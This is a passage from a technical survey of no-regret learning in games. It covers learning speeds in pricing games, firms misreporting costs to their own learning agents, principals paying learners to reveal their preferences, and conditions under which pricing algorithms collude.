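A player does not need to know which row it is in or the value of λ. It runs about log T copies of an optimistic rule, each tuned to a different curvature, and averages their actions, giving more weight to copies that have done well. As in other optimistic rules, a small penalty for moving away from its previous action offsets prediction errors in honest play.

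In zero-sum games, the dishonest regret bounds limit how much an opponent can exploit a player. Whatever the opponent does, the player's average cost is at most its cost at the Nash equilibrium plus its regret divided by T. In the linear case, an opponent who deviates can therefore raise the player's average cost above the equilibrium level by at most order 1/√T.

The same kind of bound gives much less protection in other games. Firm 1 cut firm 2's average profit from 1 to 0.47, even though firm 2's regret was of order log T. Firm 2 did as well as any fixed output could have done against what firm 1 produced, but firm 1 had chosen its outputs so that even the best fixed output would earn a low profit.

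### When weak and strong rules meet

Players can also use different rules without trying to exploit anyone. In socially concave games, average play still approaches equilibrium under any mixture of no-regret rules. In finite games, Toonsi and Shamma's local convergence result also covers higher-order rules that differ between players. These convergence results don't show which player earns more along the way.

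Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated this in finite games with 1,000 rounds per run. One player used multiplicative weights, which has low ordinary regret. The second used a standard construction with low swap regret, a stronger guarantee. This construction runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each move and divides the feedback among the copies. The table gives average payoffs per round, first with the same learning rate for both players and then with a higher rate for the second player.

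| Game | Same rate: ordinary, swap | Corrected rate: ordinary, swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-price auction | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| Second-price auction | 0.41, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11 |

At the same learning rate, the player with the stronger guarantee never did better and sometimes did far worse, because it learned more slowly. With N moves, each copy within its rule sees about 1/N of the feedback at first, so the whole rule learns about N times more slowly. In the battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different equilibrium, the fast learner settled on its favourite and the slow one had to follow. In the second-price auction, the fast learner soon bid its full value and won at a low price while its rival was still trying low bids.

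The correction equalised the learning speeds when players had two moves. In the auctions, where players had roughly twenty bids, it overshot, so the player with low swap regret learned faster and earned more. Xu and colleagues also searched random games for cases in which the stronger guarantee made a difference of more than 0.1 per round. They found none with up to five moves per player and a few with seven, of which some favoured one rule and some the other.

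These payoffs mostly reflect who learned faster in a short game. None of the simulated opponents tried to manipulate anyone, and manipulation is what low swap regret protects against.

### Choosing how fast to learn

If speed affects profits, a firm will want to choose its step size to its own advantage. In the two-firm quantity market, a fast learner gained when both firms started from low outputs and lost when they started from high ones. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice of speed as a game. In the underlying pricing game, which is finite, two firms each choose a high or a low price, and the low price earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Each firm's algorithm follows the gradient in continuous time by adjusting the probability of the high price. Both algorithms reach the low price in finite time at any speed, so the firms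 care about what they earn on the way, with later profits counting for less.

In the main example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the firm with the lower price earns 9 and the other earns −3. A firm therefore gains 1 by undercutting a rival whose price is high, and 2 by matching a rival whose price is low. The incentive to cut is stronger when the rival's price is low, which economists call strategic complementarity.

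A firm that learns faster gains from undercutting sooner, but it also makes its rival's gradient steeper, so the rival cuts its price sooner too. Suppose both firms start with a 0.9 probability of the high price, the discount rate is 1 and firm 2 learns at speed 1. Firm 1's discounted average profit would be about 2.07 if it moved to the low price immediately, and about 2.52 if it learned at speed 1. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that its best speed is about 0.908, slightly below its rival's.

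Firm 2 then has a reason to slow down as well. In the numerical equilibrium, both firms learn at a speed of about 0.479. They take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 if both learn at speed 1, and each earns about 4.29. The authors prove that equilibria of this kind exist for a range of payoffs and starting points, and that the equilibrium speed is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms learn more slowly.

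The conclusion reverses if a firm gains more by undercutting a high-price rival than by matching a low-price one, a case called strategic substitutability. A firm that cuts its price quickly then weakens its rival's incentive to follow, so the rival stays at the high price for longer. Each firm therefore always wants to be faster. Both firms choose the maximum speed if there is one, and otherwise the game has no equilibrium.

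Firms in this model can keep prices high for a long time even though each uses a simple rule that always ends at the competitive price. A regulator who checked only where the algorithms end up would miss the period of high prices. The proof relies on firms having only two prices to choose from, so how far the result extends to markets with a continuous range of prices is an open question.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

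A firm that delegates to a learning agent can also change the agent's behaviour by giving it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each report their costs or payoffs to an agent, which then uses the report to minimise regret. In one case, with continuous quantities, two firms face a price of 1 minus total output and pay ½ for each unit they produce.

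If both firms report their true costs, each agent ends up producing 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. Suppose firm 1 instead tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8. The agent produces 1/4, firm 2's agent cuts back to 1/8, and firm 1's true profit rises to 1/32. This is 12.5% more than it earns by reporting truthfully, the same percentage gain it got by committing to 1.5 in the two-firm market. The false report has the same effect as a commitment, although firm 1's agent keeps learning and has no regret when measured by the costs it was given.

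Firm 2 has the same incentive to misreport. When both misreport optimally, each reports a cost of 2/5, each agent produces 1/5, and each firm earns 1/50, 28% less than if both told the truth. Buyers gain from the lower price. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes do better by understating its costs so far that the rival's agent stops producing. These results hold for all agents with low regret, because the reported game is always socially concave.

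In the original two-firm market, production is free and the firms cannot report a cost below zero, so both report their true cost in equilibrium. If the agents accepted negative costs and only firm 1 misreported, it could report −0.75 and its agent would produce 1.5. If both firms misreported, each would report −0.6, produce 1.2 and earn 0.72, instead of the 1 it earns when both tell the truth.

Misreporting has different effects in finite games. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a player whose best move does not depend on the other's can raise its payoff from 2 to nearly 3.5 by misreporting, and both players end up better off once the other misreports too. In games like matching pennies, each player can gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport optimally, they earn exactly what they would have earned by reporting truthfully.

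### Paying learners

An outsider may want to change what learners do without playing the game. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal who watches the players of a finite game without knowing their payoffs and can pay them based on their moves.

Raising the payment for one move until a no-regret learner switches to it does not measure how much the learner preferred its old move, because earlier payments affect its later behaviour. A learner that has so far done much better than any fixed move would have can also play badly for a long time without building up regret, so its current moves may not reflect its preferences at all.

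Zhang and colleagues have the principal play a zero-sum game against the player instead. The player tries to maximise its payoff plus the payment, and the principal chooses payments to minimise that sum. The equilibrium payments cancel the player's preferences, leaving it indifferent between its moves. If both sides use no-regret rules, the average payments approach the equilibrium payments, so the principal can recover the preferences by reversing the sign of the averages. With several players, the principal sends private signals that let it study one player at a time.

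To learn the payoff differences between each player's own moves to within ε, the principal needs a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and proportional to 1/ε². These differences are all that matter for the player's behaviour. The principal can then steer the players towards an outcome it prefers. Over T rounds, its average result after subtracting payments comes within order T^(−1/4) of the best that any principal could achieve against no-regret players. The method works for every no-regret rule, but the proof covers only finite games and depends on the number of joint moves, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

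### When learning leads to collusion

In the linear quantity market, firms with low regret cannot collude for long, because their average outputs and profits must approach those of the Nash equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews supporting research, which finds that no-regret and gradient-based learners can converge to the equilibrium in concave quantity games, and that some apparent collusion in simulations may come from algorithms that explored too little.

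Low regret is not enough to rule out collusion when firms choose prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) studies two firms whose customers shift gradually towards the cheaper product. Some rules with low regret can keep prices above the competitive level, but the rules the paper simulated converged to competitive prices. Many classical rules, including multiplicative weights, learn to avoid moves that have performed worse on average, and the paper attributes the convergence to this property. Essentially the same property lets a leader exploit a learner, so a rule that protects consumers from collusion may leave the firm using it open to manipulation.

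Firms that react to past play can sustain collusion. Suppose two firms each produce 0.75, which maximises their joint profit, and each threatens to produce 1 forever if the other cheats. A firm that cheats earns 1.27 instead of 1.125 for one round, then 1 in every round after. If it values next round's profit at more than 53% of this round's, cheating lowers its total discounted profit. Gradient players never make such threats because their updates depend only on the slope of their current cost.

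Researchers first found this behaviour in pricing algorithms that use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each move in each situation. In the standard experiment, each of two firms chooses among 15 prices in response to the last pair of prices, so it must learn 3,375 values, which takes a very long time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replaces the table of values with functions of continuous prices. In some but not all runs, these algorithms reached collusive prices from which neither firm gained by deviating, and they did so much faster than Q-learning.

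Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that one family of rules always ends in collusion under certain conditions. Their firms choose quantities from a finite grid and see a noisy public record of recent outputs. Each firm holds a belief about how its rivals react to that record and plays a nearly best reply to it. The firm occasionally tests this belief against what it has observed and replaces it if the test fails. It sometimes also replaces a belief that passes, but less often the more profit it expects.

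An outcome breaks down when one firm starts experimenting, and the firm with the lowest expected profit is the most likely to do so. As experiments become rare, the firms therefore spend almost all their time in equilibria that make the worst-off firm's profit as high as possible. If firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe outputs accurately, the worst-off firm in every such equilibrium earns more than the lowest profit that any firm makes at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

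The theorem describes the limit in which experiments are very rare, and it gives no rate of convergence. I expect convergence to be slow because firms draw new beliefs at random from a finite set. The firms also need much more information than gradient players do, because they must calculate how their own outputs will affect the public record and their later profits.
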